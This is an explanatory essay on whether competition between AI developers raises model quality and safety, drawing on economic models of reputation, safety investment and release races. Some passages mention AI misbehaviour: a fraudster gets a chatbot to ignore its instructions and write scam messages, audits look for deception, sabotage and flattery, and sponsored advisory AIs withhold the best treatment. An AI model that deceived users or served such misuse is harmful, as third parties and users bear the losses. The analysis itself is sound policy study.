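# Does competition between AI developers improve quality without a triggering accident?

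## What is meant by quality, competition and a triggering accident

Companies that train general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete for individual users and business customers. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether competition by itself makes the models more accurate, reliable and safe, or whether serious improvement comes only after a disaster. One view is that competition is enough, because customers leave products that fail them. Another is that competition makes things worse, because a company that stops to take precautions falls behind those that don't. A third is that the outcome depends on who can see a failure and who bears the consequences.

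Some of this disagreement is about words. *Quality* here means how well a product does what its buyer needs, which for an AI model includes accuracy, consistency and safety. *Reliability* is narrower and means giving correct and acceptable results every time, including when someone repeats a task or varies it slightly. A model that answers the same question correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth has good average accuracy but poor reliability. *Safety* means freedom from harm to users, third parties or society, whether or not the buyer notices the harm. Much of the argument depends on counting safety as part of quality, which stretches the ordinary meaning of "quality" a little because a buyer may not particularly need a product to be harmless to strangers.

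One part of quality can also improve while another gets worse. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), treats reliability, factuality and safety as separate dimensions and cites research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy. A claim that "quality rose" therefore means little unless it specifies which part.

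### Three failures of one chatbot

Suppose a travel company that sells flights and hotel rooms online adds a chatbot to its website. It pays a *developer* (a company that trains general-purpose models, also called a lab) for access to a model and builds that model into its own service, which makes the travel company a *deployer*. It is also an *enterprise buyer*, an organisation that buys AI for its own operations, usually under contract. The chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a day and has permission to look up and change bookings.

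Suppose first that it misstates the refund rule in one conversation out of 200. That makes fifty wrong answers a day, each of them a *hallucination*, a false statement that the model presents as fact. Travellers claim refunds that the company does not give, they complain, and the service desk learns of the problem almost at once. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, settled a real dispute of this kind. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Airline employees later explained that the airline did not allow this. The tribunal held the airline responsible for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt $650.88, which Thompson (2024) describes as essentially the difference between the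 two fares. A chatbot from 2022 may well have run on older technology than today's models, but the failure is the same. Moffatt bore the loss at first, and the ruling then shifted it to the company that had put the chatbot on its site.

Economists call a product like this an *experience good*, meaning that the buyer learns its quality by using it. The economist Phillip Nelson distinguished a brand's search qualities, which a consumer can determine by inspection before buying, from its experience qualities, which the consumer cannot determine beforehand. The chatbot's price is a search quality, while how well it handles the refund rule is an experience quality, because the travel company finds out by running it. The usual hope for experience goods is that a disappointed buyer goes elsewhere next time.

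Now suppose the chatbot also deletes a customer's records by mistake once in every five million conversations. At 10,000 conversations a day, that is one deletion every 500 days on average. A careful travel company might run a ninety-day trial before committing, covering 900,000 conversations. If the deletions are independent of one another, the trial has about an 84% chance of seeing none. For a rival model that deletes records ten times less often, the chance is about 98%. So the company will most likely see two clean trials and conclude that the models are equally good, even though one deletes records ten times as often as the other. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in five million, it would need about fifteen million conversations without a deletion, which would take a little over four years.

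For this sort of failure, the chatbot is a *credence good*, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Standard examples are car repairs and medical treatment, where the customer often cannot tell whether the work was necessary. Nelson applied his distinction to qualities rather than whole products. In that sense, the same chatbot is an experience good for refunds and a credence good for rare deletions. More use turns some credence qualities into experience qualities, since a company with a hundred times the traffic would encounter the deletion every five days.

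Even then, the travel company might not know what caused the failure. If a booking vanishes, the cause could be a clerk, the database, the company's own software that connects the database to the model, or the model. *Attribution* means tracing a harm to the product and the company that caused it. Without it, the travel company has no reason to blame the developer or switch to another. Legal responsibility is also unclear. Stanford HAI describes the ownership of AI systems as ill-specified, which leaves open whether developers or their customers should answer for failures.

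The remaining failure is misuse and involves no malfunction. A fraudster gets the travel company's model to ignore its instructions and write a few hundred convincing messages about a cancelled hotel booking, each asking for card details. The messages go to people who have never dealt with the travel company, and some of them lose money. The travel company loses perhaps a few dollars in model fees, which the developer collects. A cost that falls on people who are not party to the sale is an *externality*. Careful shopping by the travel company does not remove it, because other people bear the loss. The victims cannot take their custom elsewhere, since they were never customers. They also face the attribution problem in its worst form, because a fraudulent message need not show which model wrote it.

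Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, likewise distinguish malicious use from malfunctions, and they note that people already use AI-generated content for purposes including scams, fraud and blackmail. They consider such harms well documented, but find that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. This matters for any argument about competition because buyers, insurers and lawmakers have trouble responding to harms without such data.

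The scam is both misuse and an externality, but either can occur without the other. A fraudster who used the chatbot to steal from the travel company itself would be misusing it, but the cost would fall on the buyer, who would have every reason to demand a fix. A deletion that ruined the plans of a hotel that had no contract with anyone in the chain would be a malfunction with an external cost.

### How developers earn money and what they compete on

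How much a developer cares about these failures depends partly on where its money comes from. Individuals pay monthly subscriptions for assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Businesses mostly pay for use. The developer charges them for each token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) that goes into or comes out of the model. Larger customers may sign enterprise contracts that fix a discount and a minimum spend over several years.

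Business customers now bring in most of the revenue at two of the leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the company's IPO prospectus that it took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, roughly 80% of it from enterprise customers paying for what they used. OpenAI began the year with about 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from businesses. By August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, was telling shareholders that most revenue came from businesses, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which cites CNBC.

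So the travel company is the kind of customer that developers want, and it has some power over them. Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has also committed to at least $475 billion of future computing purchases, and it owes much of that sum regardless of how much its customers use. Losing business quickly hurts a developer in that position, so it has a reason to tie customers down. Anthropic increasingly offers cheaper tokens to customers who accept multi-year deals they cannot cancel, and accepting one would weaken the travel company's threat to leave.

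Developers compete for such customers on capability (how hard a task the model can do), price, speed of release and reliability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period of weaker model quality relative to its rivals. Revenue still grew 45% in three months, and Mowshowitz mentions other possible causes of the slowdown, including customers' dislike of the company's data-retention terms and a seasonal dip.

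Pressure on price is easier to see. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calls the risk of business customers switching to cheaper models "existential" and says some models anyone can download are just as good. If Rogers is right, a developer that spends money to prevent rare deletions must recover the cost from buyers who compare prices and cannot see what the spending achieved.

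Frequent releases make it harder for a buyer to judge a model's quality from experience. Azhar (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. The travel company needed four years without a deletion to rule out the deletion rate described above. At this pace, the developer will have replaced the model several times before the company has learned much about it, and a good record with one model is only indirect evidence about the next.

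On reliability, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, says that Anthropic has to maintain trust and accuracy so that people keep using its products, and that it has to become so deeply integrated into its customers' work that switching is almost impossible. Both keep customers, but they affect quality differently. A developer that relies on accuracy has to keep its products accurate because its customers are free to leave. Deep integration weakens that pressure, because customers who want to leave after a mistake can't easily do so.

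### What counts as a triggering accident

A *triggering accident* is a failure so harmful and visible that it changes what buyers demand, what insurers cover or what the law requires. Suppose the chatbot deletes two million travellers' bookings on a holiday weekend. Airlines turn people away at the gate, the story leads the news for a week, and within months insurers refuse to cover any chatbot that can alter records without a human's approval. Unlike the effects of an ordinary failure, this change reaches travel companies that had no part in the accident and developers whose models never deleted anything.

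Ordinary problems can also prompt a company to act. Deployers learn about faults from everyday complaints, such as a traveller's anger over a refused refund, and enough complaints may lose the developer a contract. In a near miss, the chatbot issues the command to delete a record and a permission check blocks it. No one is hurt, but an engineer who reads the log may take the permission away. A scandal is public embarrassment that may involve very little harm, such as when a newspaper publishes screenshots of the chatbot insulting a bereaved customer. A published test result can rank a model last at following refund policies, which gives buyers a reason to avoid it before they have had any trouble with it themselves.

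Official vocabularies make some of these distinctions. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), proposes calling an event an "AI incident" when an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or damage to property. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, like the blocked deletion, is an "AI hazard". The OECD also has terms for graver events, including "serious AI incident" and "AI disaster". All these terms classify events by the harm done or threatened. A "triggering accident" must also prompt a response, so a disaster that left demand, insurance and law unchanged would not qualify.

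Near misses deserve their own category because, if someone reports them, people can learn what an accident would have taught them without anyone being harmed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine incident-reporting systems in safety-critical industries and draws out points for AI, including near-miss reporting and the thresholds for compulsory reports.

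Incidents are far more common than triggering accidents. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025 and 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor, which gathers news reports automatically in many languages, peaked at 435 in January 2026 alone. The two counts differ more because of their methods than because of what actually happened, and the database's editors depend on submissions that favour English-language media and conspicuous cases. Both counts may miss a scam whose victims never learn that a model wrote the message. Still, insurers and legislatures do not change course hundreds of times a year, so nearly all recorded incidents must fall short of the definition of a triggering accident.

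Defining an accident partly by its consequences risks circularity, because anyone who looks only at events that changed the rules will find that accidents change the rules. The definition reduces this risk by referring to demand, insurance and law while leaving open whether the product then got better, since a new law may produce only paperwork. Harmful, visible failures that changed nothing must also be considered, because they count against the idea that disaster reliably brings improvement.

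Judging any case then requires knowing whether quality rose and what happened just before it rose. To know whether it rose, the same part of quality must be measured at two dates. If the chatbot's refund errors fall from one in 200 conversations to one in 2,000, accuracy has improved, though the deletion rate may not have changed. If those errors fall soon after the travel company threatened to move to a rival, the timing suggests that competition caused the improvement. If the developer limits the model's power to delete records only after the holiday-weekend disaster, the timing suggests that the accident prompted the change. Timing alone proves neither, because a developer may have begun the work long before the event that seems to explain it, and because models also improve when researchers find a better method that every company then adopts.

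## The case that competition improves quality by itself

A travel company whose chatbot misquotes the refund rule fifty times a day loses money through extra staff time, goodwill refunds and customers who book elsewhere next time. It can stop most of that loss by switching to a model that gets the rule right. The developer of the first model then loses the account, unless it sees the risk and fixes the fault first. These small daily losses give both companies enough reason to act without a disaster.

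The pressure reaches other developers because buyers compare each model with the best one available. While every model gets refunds wrong, customers accept the errors as part of using AI. Once one developer fixes them, customers have a reason to switch, so the other developers have to match the fix even if their own customers haven't complained. In December 2025, Fortune described an industry where rankings can change overnight and a company can soon lose its gains. A leading developer that stops improving can therefore expect to be overtaken soon.

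The argument that competition improves quality by itself is most convincing for accuracy, which buyers want anyway. Some people make the bolder claim that competition also improves *alignment*, the work of getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, the policy analyst Will Rinehart (2026) responds to an audience member who feared that competition would lead companies to skimp on testing. He argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies powerful reasons to build better alignment tools.

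The main example is Petri, an AI agent that tests another model in realistic conversations, trying to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour. A separate model then scores the result. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, calls this "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning that researchers can try a change and keep it if the score improves. Rinehart reports that scores improved sharply at Anthropic during 2025 and that Google and OpenAI also made significant progress.

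Rinehart doesn't explain why rivalry would produce such a tool. A plausible reason is that faster checks let a company in a hurry release sooner. If testing a model by hand takes six weeks, an automated audit that finds the same faults overnight is worth a lot of money. Rinehart also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that nobody knows in advance which precautions will work, so society has to search for safety by trial and error, with each correction making the next one easier. On that view, a company that stops building because the next step might be dangerous also gives up the knowledge it would need to manage the danger.

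Rinehart makes an exception for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which "is a different story altogether". xAI sells to much the same market and faces the same rivals, so competition alone can't explain why the other three developers improved. Their researchers may have built these tools mainly because they cared about the problem. Rinehart also warns that the trend may not hold for much more capable models.

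### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic's leaders describe a more deliberate process, a *race to the top*, in which rivals raise their safety standards because one of them has shown that doing so wins customers, staff or goodwill. Co-founder Jared Kaplan said "there should be a race to the top on safer AI," according to City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a ‘race to the top’ in AI safety*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has argued that a company that does well on safety without falling behind commercially leads its rivals to improve too, because regulators, job-seekers and sometimes customers start to expect the same from them.

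Amodei gave examples in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, published as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Anthropic was the first developer to publish a responsible scaling policy, a safety framework that requires stricter security and deployment measures as models become more dangerous. Amodei said the other companies all followed within a few months, and that Anthropic sometimes follows them. Anthropic also delayed its first Claude model by about six months because it was unsure of the model's safety, and for four years it paid a team to study the inner workings of models although the work had no commercial value.

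Only the scaling policy is an example of a race to the top. Amodei says the delay lost Anthropic business, and the research earned nothing for years. In both cases, the company spent on safety despite competition, perhaps hoping to influence others later. Even the scaling policy spread more slowly than Amodei suggested. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta took seventeen months to publish its own framework. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened the policy's commitment to delay potentially dangerous development and made any delay depend on its position against rivals, according to The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026).

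Customers sometimes reward a company for taking a stand. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. But downloading an app takes little effort, and these users were responding to a public dispute rather than to anything they had learned about the model's behavior. Anthropic's own case doesn't rely on competition alone. In a statement on the company's website, Amodei supported a national AI standard and a California law, SB 53, that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols.

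### How much a reputation has to be worth

The threat of losing customers only works on a developer that has something to lose. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out how much a firm must stand to lose. They imagined a market where no court enforces promises and managers don't value honesty for its own sake. The product is an experience good, but anyone who gets a bad one tells everyone else, and nobody buys from that firm on trust again.

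Klein and Leffler showed that the threat of losing customers keeps quality high only if the price is high enough for the lost future profits to outweigh the one-time gain from cheating. If competition drives the price down to the cost of making a good product, an honest firm earns nothing above its costs, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. It earns more by selling one batch of low-quality goods at the price of good ones and then leaving the market. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality, so that is all they get.

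A simple version puts numbers on this. Suppose a developer earns a margin *m* from a customer each year and could save an amount *s* by skimping on quality. If it skimps, the customer finds out with probability *d* and leaves for good. The developer discounts future income at a rate *r*, so a yearly income of *m* that starts next year is worth *m/r* today. Skimping for a year gains *s* and loses, on average, *d* times *m/r*. Honesty therefore pays when

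*d* × *m/r* ≥ *s*, which is the same as *m* ≥ *rs/d*.

The same condition applies to a developer that plans to skimp every year until someone notices. It follows from comparing the developer's expected income, worth (*m + s*)/(*r + d*), with *m/r*.

If *r* = 0.1, *s* = 20 and *d* = 0.9, the margin has to be at least 0.1 × 20 / 0.9, or about 2.2. So a developer that could save 20 by skimping will stay honest for a margin a ninth as large, if the customer is very likely to notice and the developer cares about the future. This is a strong result for failures like the refund errors, but it weakens quickly when failures are hard to see. At *d* = 0.01, the margin would have to be 200.

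Impatience also raises the margin a developer needs. A developer that is short of cash, and values next year's income at only two-thirds of this year's, has *r* = 0.5 and needs a margin of about 11. A long contract that the customer can't cancel has a similar effect to poor detection. Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers communicate perfectly, but noted that the necessary price rises if buyers forget, if they don't talk to one another or if new buyers arrive who know nothing of the past. If buyers can't tell which developer is responsible for a bad product, the whole industry suffers and that developer bears only a share of the loss.

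The inequality also shows that price competition can undermine quality competition. Every buyer who moves to the cheapest model helps push *m* down, and once *m* falls below 2.2 in the example, the developer does better by skimping on quality. AI developers have some protection against this because they can't recover what they spent on training a model. Klein and Leffler measured the margin against costs that a firm could recover by leaving the business, so training costs don't reduce it. When customers leave, a developer therefore stands to lose whatever it earns above the cost of running the model, even if the company as a whole is making a loss.

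All this explains why a firm would keep a promise about quality, but not why quality would rise, which depends on how much firms invest in improving it.

### Rival deployers and the safety they pay for

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models that choice with an example very similar to the travel company. Several travel agencies use a chatbot from the same developer, and it sometimes gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each accident damages the agency's reputation or leads to fines. The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with the developer over the fee, decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and competes with the other agencies for travellers.

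More data means fewer accidents, but each extra example helps less than the one before. Tsoy writes the accident cost of each sale as *b/k*^β. Here *k* is the amount of safety data, *b* is how costly accidents are when there is little data, and β is how quickly data reduces them. Each example costs the agency λ. One more quantity, *A*, measures how much profit the agency loses when its cost per sale goes up by one unit. The agency chooses *k* to make *Ab/k*^β + λ*k* as small as possible, so it keeps adding data until the last example saves exactly what it costs. That gives

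*k* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

This is the total amount of training the agency wants. The agency counts the developer's training towards that total, but at a discount, because general data suit the agency's business less well. It pays only for the rest.

Competition affects the answer through *A*. Let *n* be the number of agencies (Tsoy writes *m*), and let γ be how easily travellers swap one for another, from 0 for unrelated services to nearly 1 for interchangeable ones. *M* is the size of the market and *q* is each agency's sales per consumer. An agency that looks after its own profit has

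*A* = 2(2 + γ(*n* − 2))*Mq* / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(*n* − 1))].

If the agencies and the developer instead chose safety together to maximise their combined profit, the corresponding value would be

*A*(joint) = 2*Mq* / (2 + γ(*n* − 1)).

The ratio of the two is (2 + γ(*n* − 2))/(2 − γ). With five agencies and γ = 0.8, that is 4.4/1.2, or about 3.7. When β = 1, investment grows with the square root of *A*, so each agency invests about 1.9 times as much as it would under a joint decision, as long as the developer has invested little.

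The gap exists because a safer chatbot lets an agency win travellers from its rivals. In this example, about 73 cents of every dollar an agency gains by cutting its costs comes from the other agencies' profits. An agency acting alone counts that money as a gain, but the agencies deciding as a group would not. This supports the optimists, because competition keeps rivals from spending less on safety even when they would all prefer to.

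The five agencies spend more when they compete than they would as a cartel, but this doesn't show that adding rivals increases safety. Tsoy's formulas imply that moving from two agencies to five, with γ at 0.8 and β at 1, lowers the safety data each one wants by about a fifth. With no close rivals (γ near 0), each would want about 36% more than it does at 0.8. Rivals take away sales, and a safer chatbot is worth less to a company that sells less.

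The developer's own investment partly makes up for this. One round of training benefits every agency that uses the model, so the return grows with the number of agencies. With enough agencies, the developer may invest so much that the agencies add nothing themselves. Its incentive is still too weak, because it collects only part of the benefit through its fees. If the developer and an agency have equal bargaining power, the developer receives half of the agency's gain from the chatbot under a flat subscription. Under per-token fees, it receives about 35% in the five-agency example. The agencies might all be better off paying for a safer model, but each negotiates separately and cannot commit the others.

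Tsoy's main model has only one developer, so the rivalry in it is between deployers. An appendix sketches a version with several developers, in which safety investments stay the same and only the fees fall. This is weak evidence against the idea that rivalry between developers improves safety, because the result is more or less built into the setup. The sketch matches each agency with a developer before the developers decide how much to invest, so no developer can win a customer by being safer. The appendix also considers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Total safety investment is generally lower when agencies rely on these, because no developer is paid to do training that benefits all the agencies.

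The model covers ordinary errors that become less common with more training data, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophes. An accident matters in the model only to the extent that someone in the supply chain pays for it. Some of those payments are fines, so even the investment that Tsoy attributes to the market depends partly on the law.

### Good advice from several biased AIs

Klein and Leffler's argument relies on a firm's fear of losing customers, but the model in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) does not. In this model, several AIs advise one user, and each tries to influence what the user does. None of the AIs has exactly the same goals as the user. The paper examines when competition between such AIs still gives the user advice as good as a perfectly aligned AI would give.

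Their main condition is that the user's values lie close to the *convex hull* of the AIs' values, meaning that some weighted average of the AIs' values is close to the user's. One of their examples is a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. The table adds invented scores for a single patient, where a higher number means a better outcome by the doctor's or the AI's values.

| Treatment | Doctor | AI sponsored by the maker of X | AI sponsored by the maker of Y | Average of the two AIs |
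|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Drug Y | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Rest | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose first that the two drugs are the only options. Each AI is badly biased, but the biases cancel out, so the average of the AIs' scores exactly matches the doctor's. If the doctor is about to prescribe Y, honest advice would change the choice to X. The doctor would gain 2 points, the AI sponsored by X's maker would gain 8 and the other AI would lose 4, so the AIs' average gain would also be 2. Because their average matches the doctor's score, honest advice that helps the doctor must also help at least one AI. That AI then has a reason to give the advice, so bad advice can't last.

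Suppose the doctor could also prescribe rest, which is best for this patient but earns neither company anything. Telling the doctor about rest would lower both AIs' scores, so neither does it. The doctor prescribes X and gets 6 points when 8 were available. Competition corrects the biases that differ between the AIs, but it doesn't correct their shared bias against rest, because no weighting of the two AIs would rank rest above both drugs.

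Collina and colleagues prove three main results about an *equilibrium*, a situation in which no AI could do better by changing only its own behaviour. They measure everyone's satisfaction from 0 to 1 and write ε for the largest gap between the user's values and the weighted average.

- A user who can consult every AI does at least as well as with a perfectly aligned AI, minus 2ε. This requires that a perfectly aligned AI could lead the user to the best possible action.
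- A less calculating user, who reports beliefs honestly and usually but not always picks the better option, still comes close to the best possible outcome. The guarantee loses a little more for imperfect communication and imperfect choices. It also requires that the user's and the AIs' information overlap, so that learning one is less useful to somebody who already has the other.
- A user who evaluates all the AIs and then works only with the best one again does at least as well as with a perfectly aligned AI, minus 2ε. Here the proof needs no extra assumption about what a perfectly aligned AI could teach the user.

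The last of these most closely resembles an enterprise buyer who runs a trial and then signs with one supplier. It assumes that the evaluation reveals each AI's true average quality, including the effect of any failures too rare to appear in a ninety-day trial.

Experiments can test whether real models meet the convex-hull condition. Collina and colleagues had a language model play the user and judge 1,000 moral scenarios, then created 100 imperfect versions of it by rewording its instructions. The best weighted average of the 100 had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. In a similar test against people's average film ratings, the error fell by about 71%. A plain average did much worse than the weighted one, and for films it was less accurate than the best single AI.

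Rewording one set of instructions tends to scatter the errors around the right answer, which makes the condition easier to meet. But the results were similar when the researchers started from six quite different characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst. They also compared nine language models with individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys, and again a weighted combination of the models came closer to people's views than any single model did. These results are some evidence that models' biases differ in useful ways, at least on questions of taste and opinion.

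The researchers also simulated the competition itself, with up to six AIs and a user who picks the best one. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and usually better. In most cases, adding a second AI improved the outcome significantly. A few competitors may therefore be enough, if they differ in the right way.

The AIs also have to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, each of whom plans as if the other didn't exist. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The lawyers' values add up exactly to the judge's, yet the judge averages only 5/3, the same as by convicting everyone without hearing any advice. Just asking several biased AIs therefore doesn't guarantee a good answer.

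The theorems rest on strong assumptions. The user has to know how each AI tends to behave and draw the right conclusions from what it says, and the AIs have to reach an equilibrium that may be very hard to compute. Many AIs may also be needed. If each AI's values differ from the user's only by independent random error, a formula in the paper shows that about 275 AIs are enough to be 95% sure that their simple average is within 0.1 of the user's values, given three possible actions and two possible situations. Fewer may be enough, especially with well-chosen weights, but only a handful of companies train the leading models, and they use similar methods.

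Fees per token also give developers a common interest in chatbots that write longer answers than the customer needs. This is a shared bias, like the drug companies' silence about rest, and competition between the developers' AIs would not remove it through the mechanism in this model. Customers might still switch to a cheaper supplier, as in the older argument about reputation, but only if they notice the bill.

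The theorems' guarantees also cover only the user. If a fraudster asks the travel company's chatbot to write scam messages, the fraudster is the user, so an AI that perfectly serves the user's aims will make those messages effective.

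## The case that competition makes developers cut safety work

Suppose a developer has a new model ready to sell, and its engineers want six more weeks to test for rare failures such as the mistaken deletions. The tests would use staff and computing power that could otherwise serve customers or improve the next model. They would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, but $950 million of it would fall on people who have no contract with the developer and will never trace their losses to it. The tests are therefore worth $50 million to the developer, and it will skip them if the six-week delay costs more.

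A developer without rivals would have just as little reason to protect strangers as one with rivals. But if it delayed a release by six weeks for safety work, most of its customers would still be waiting, so it would lose relatively little money. If it has rivals, some of those customers will sign with another company and may never come back. Competition therefore makes caution more expensive for developers, who already ignore the harm to strangers.

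The argument depends on the size of the *first-mover advantage*, the lasting gain from releasing before rivals. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several sources of this advantage. Early users' questions and corrections help a developer improve its next model. A developer with the best model can also use it to write code and so build the next one faster. Once an assistant has learned a customer's habits, switching to another is inconvenient. However, Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models that are at most six months old, so a lead in model quality may not last long, even if the customers it attracts stay.

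Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) built an early model in which several teams race to create the first advanced AI and can improve their chances by taking fewer precautions. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. They mainly studied how that risk changes with what the teams know about their own strength and their rivals' progress. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues warn that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk, and that developers have reasons to keep important information to themselves.

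*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), however, argues that fierce competition should bring considerable safety investment for many types of accident, because safety is often hard to separate from product quality. On this account, companies neglect forward-looking research into catastrophic risks, which may serve their long-term interests but doesn't help them win the market this year. So competition could lead a developer to reduce refund errors quickly while it still neglects failures that its customers don't notice.

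### One firm deciding whether to test

Choi and colleagues start with a single firm and two periods. The firm can release its model now, or spend the first period testing it and then decide whether to release it. The model is unsafe with probability λ. If it is safe, each period on the market brings the firm a profit *B* and brings consumers a benefit *C* beyond what they pay. If it is unsafe, releasing it causes harm *D*, of which the firm pays only *L*, its liability. Everyone then sees the problem and the firm withdraws the model, so the harm happens once. Testing never flags a safe model as unsafe, and it detects an unsafe one with probability β.

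Suppose the two periods count equally. Releasing now earns *B* twice if the model is safe and costs *L* if it isn't, so the firm expects

2(1 − λ)*B* − λ*L*.

Testing first gives up one period of profit, but the firm pays *L* only if the model is unsafe and the test misses it. It then expects

(1 − λ)*B* − λ(1 − β)*L*.

Subtracting one from the other, the firm prefers to release now if

(1 − λ)*B* > λβ*L*.

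The left side is the profit it would lose by waiting, and the right side is the liability it would avoid by testing. Society makes the same comparison with everyone's gains and losses included, so it prefers release now if

(1 − λ)(*B* + *C*) > λβ*D*.

The two conditions agree for every level of risk only if *D*/*L* = (*B* + *C*)/*B*. Subtracting 1 from each side gives

(*D* − *L*)/*L* = *C*/*B*.

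The firm's choice matches society's exactly when the harm it doesn't pay for, divided by its liability, equals the consumers' benefit divided by the firm's profit. The firm then ignores the same proportion of the harm it does as of the good it does. The same condition applies if the second period counts for more or less than the first.

Suppose a model could cause a harm of 100, with a liability of 20, a profit of 10 and a consumer benefit of 40. The unpaid harm is 80, so the ratio of unpaid harm to liability (80/20) and the ratio of consumer benefit to profit (40/10) are both 4. If the test is perfect, it is better for both the firm and society to release the model untested when the chance of harm is below one in three, and to test it otherwise. If the liability falls to 5, the unpaid harm rises to 95 and the first ratio rises to 19, while the second stays at 4. The firm then starts testing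 only when the chance of harm reaches two in three, so it will release an untested model with a 60% chance of harm.

Making the firm pay for all the harm would instead lead it to test too often. With a liability of 100, it would test whenever the risk exceeded one in eleven, and consumers would often wait for a model that was worth releasing at once. In this example the best liability is 20, because the firm receives only a fifth of the total benefit.

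### What a rival adds

So far the example has had only one firm, which errs only when liability is set badly. To see what a rival changes, we can keep liability at 20, the level at which a single firm chooses correctly, and assume a 40% chance that the model is unsafe. A single firm would test, because releasing now would lose money in the first period: the expected gain (0.6 × 10 = 6) is less than the expected liability (0.4 × 20 = 8).

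Now suppose two firms have models with the same flaws, so either both models are safe or neither is. If both firms release at the same time, they split the market, profit and liability equally. If only one releases early and its model proves safe, it keeps most of the market after the other arrives. Choi and colleagues' formulas give the following expected profits for each firm, still assuming a perfect test.

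| Share the early firm keeps | Both release early | Both test first | Releases early alone | Tests while the rival releases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.4 | Both test |
| 80% | 2 | 3 | 2.8 | 1.2 | Each copies what it expects the other to do |
| 90% | 2 | 3 | 3.4 | 0.6 | Both release early |

When the early firm keeps 90%, each firm does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does. A firm that releases early gets 3.4 instead of 3 if its rival tests, and 2 instead of 0.6 if its rival also releases early. Both firms therefore release untested models and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had tested. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. Society is also worse off, even though the liability is exactly right for a single firm.

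At 80%, each firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, so fear of missing out can lead both to release early. A firm that trusts its rival to test will also test, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2.8, but a firm that expects its rival to release will also release, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1.2. The rival's early release reduces the loss a firm expects from releasing early, since the two firms then split the expected first-period loss. A credible promise to wait could therefore help both firms, and a rumour that one was about to launch could be enough to make both release. Choi and colleagues show that these cases considerably widen the range of conditions in which firms release too early.

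Similar technology makes the race more likely. If the two models had unrelated flaws, both would be safe only 36% of the time instead of 60%. A firm would less often face a safe rival in the second period, so it would gain less from having arrived first. At a 90% share, whether a firm raced would then depend on what it expected the other to do, and fear of missing out could still lead both to race. Developers that build models by much the same methods, and so share many of the same flaws, are closer to the more dangerous case.

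### When each firm waits for the other

The opposite fault appears when tests are poor and a firm can learn much from its rival's experience. Suppose the test detects only 70% of unsafe models, the chance of harm is 45%, and an early firm keeps 60% of the market. The two models again share the same flaws, so a firm that waits learns everything it needs by watching what happens to its rival.

Each firm would make 1.0 if both released early and about 0.5 if both tested first. But a firm that released early alone would lose 0.2, while its rival watched and made 2.2. Neither wants to release first, so both test. With the earlier figures for harm and consumer benefit, society would also do better if both released early, because the imperfect test may let an unsafe model through later anyway.

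That conclusion holds only if a firm can withdraw its model and stop the harm. A developer can switch off a faulty chatbot, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If the harm continues after everyone has learned about it, early release loses its value as an experiment.

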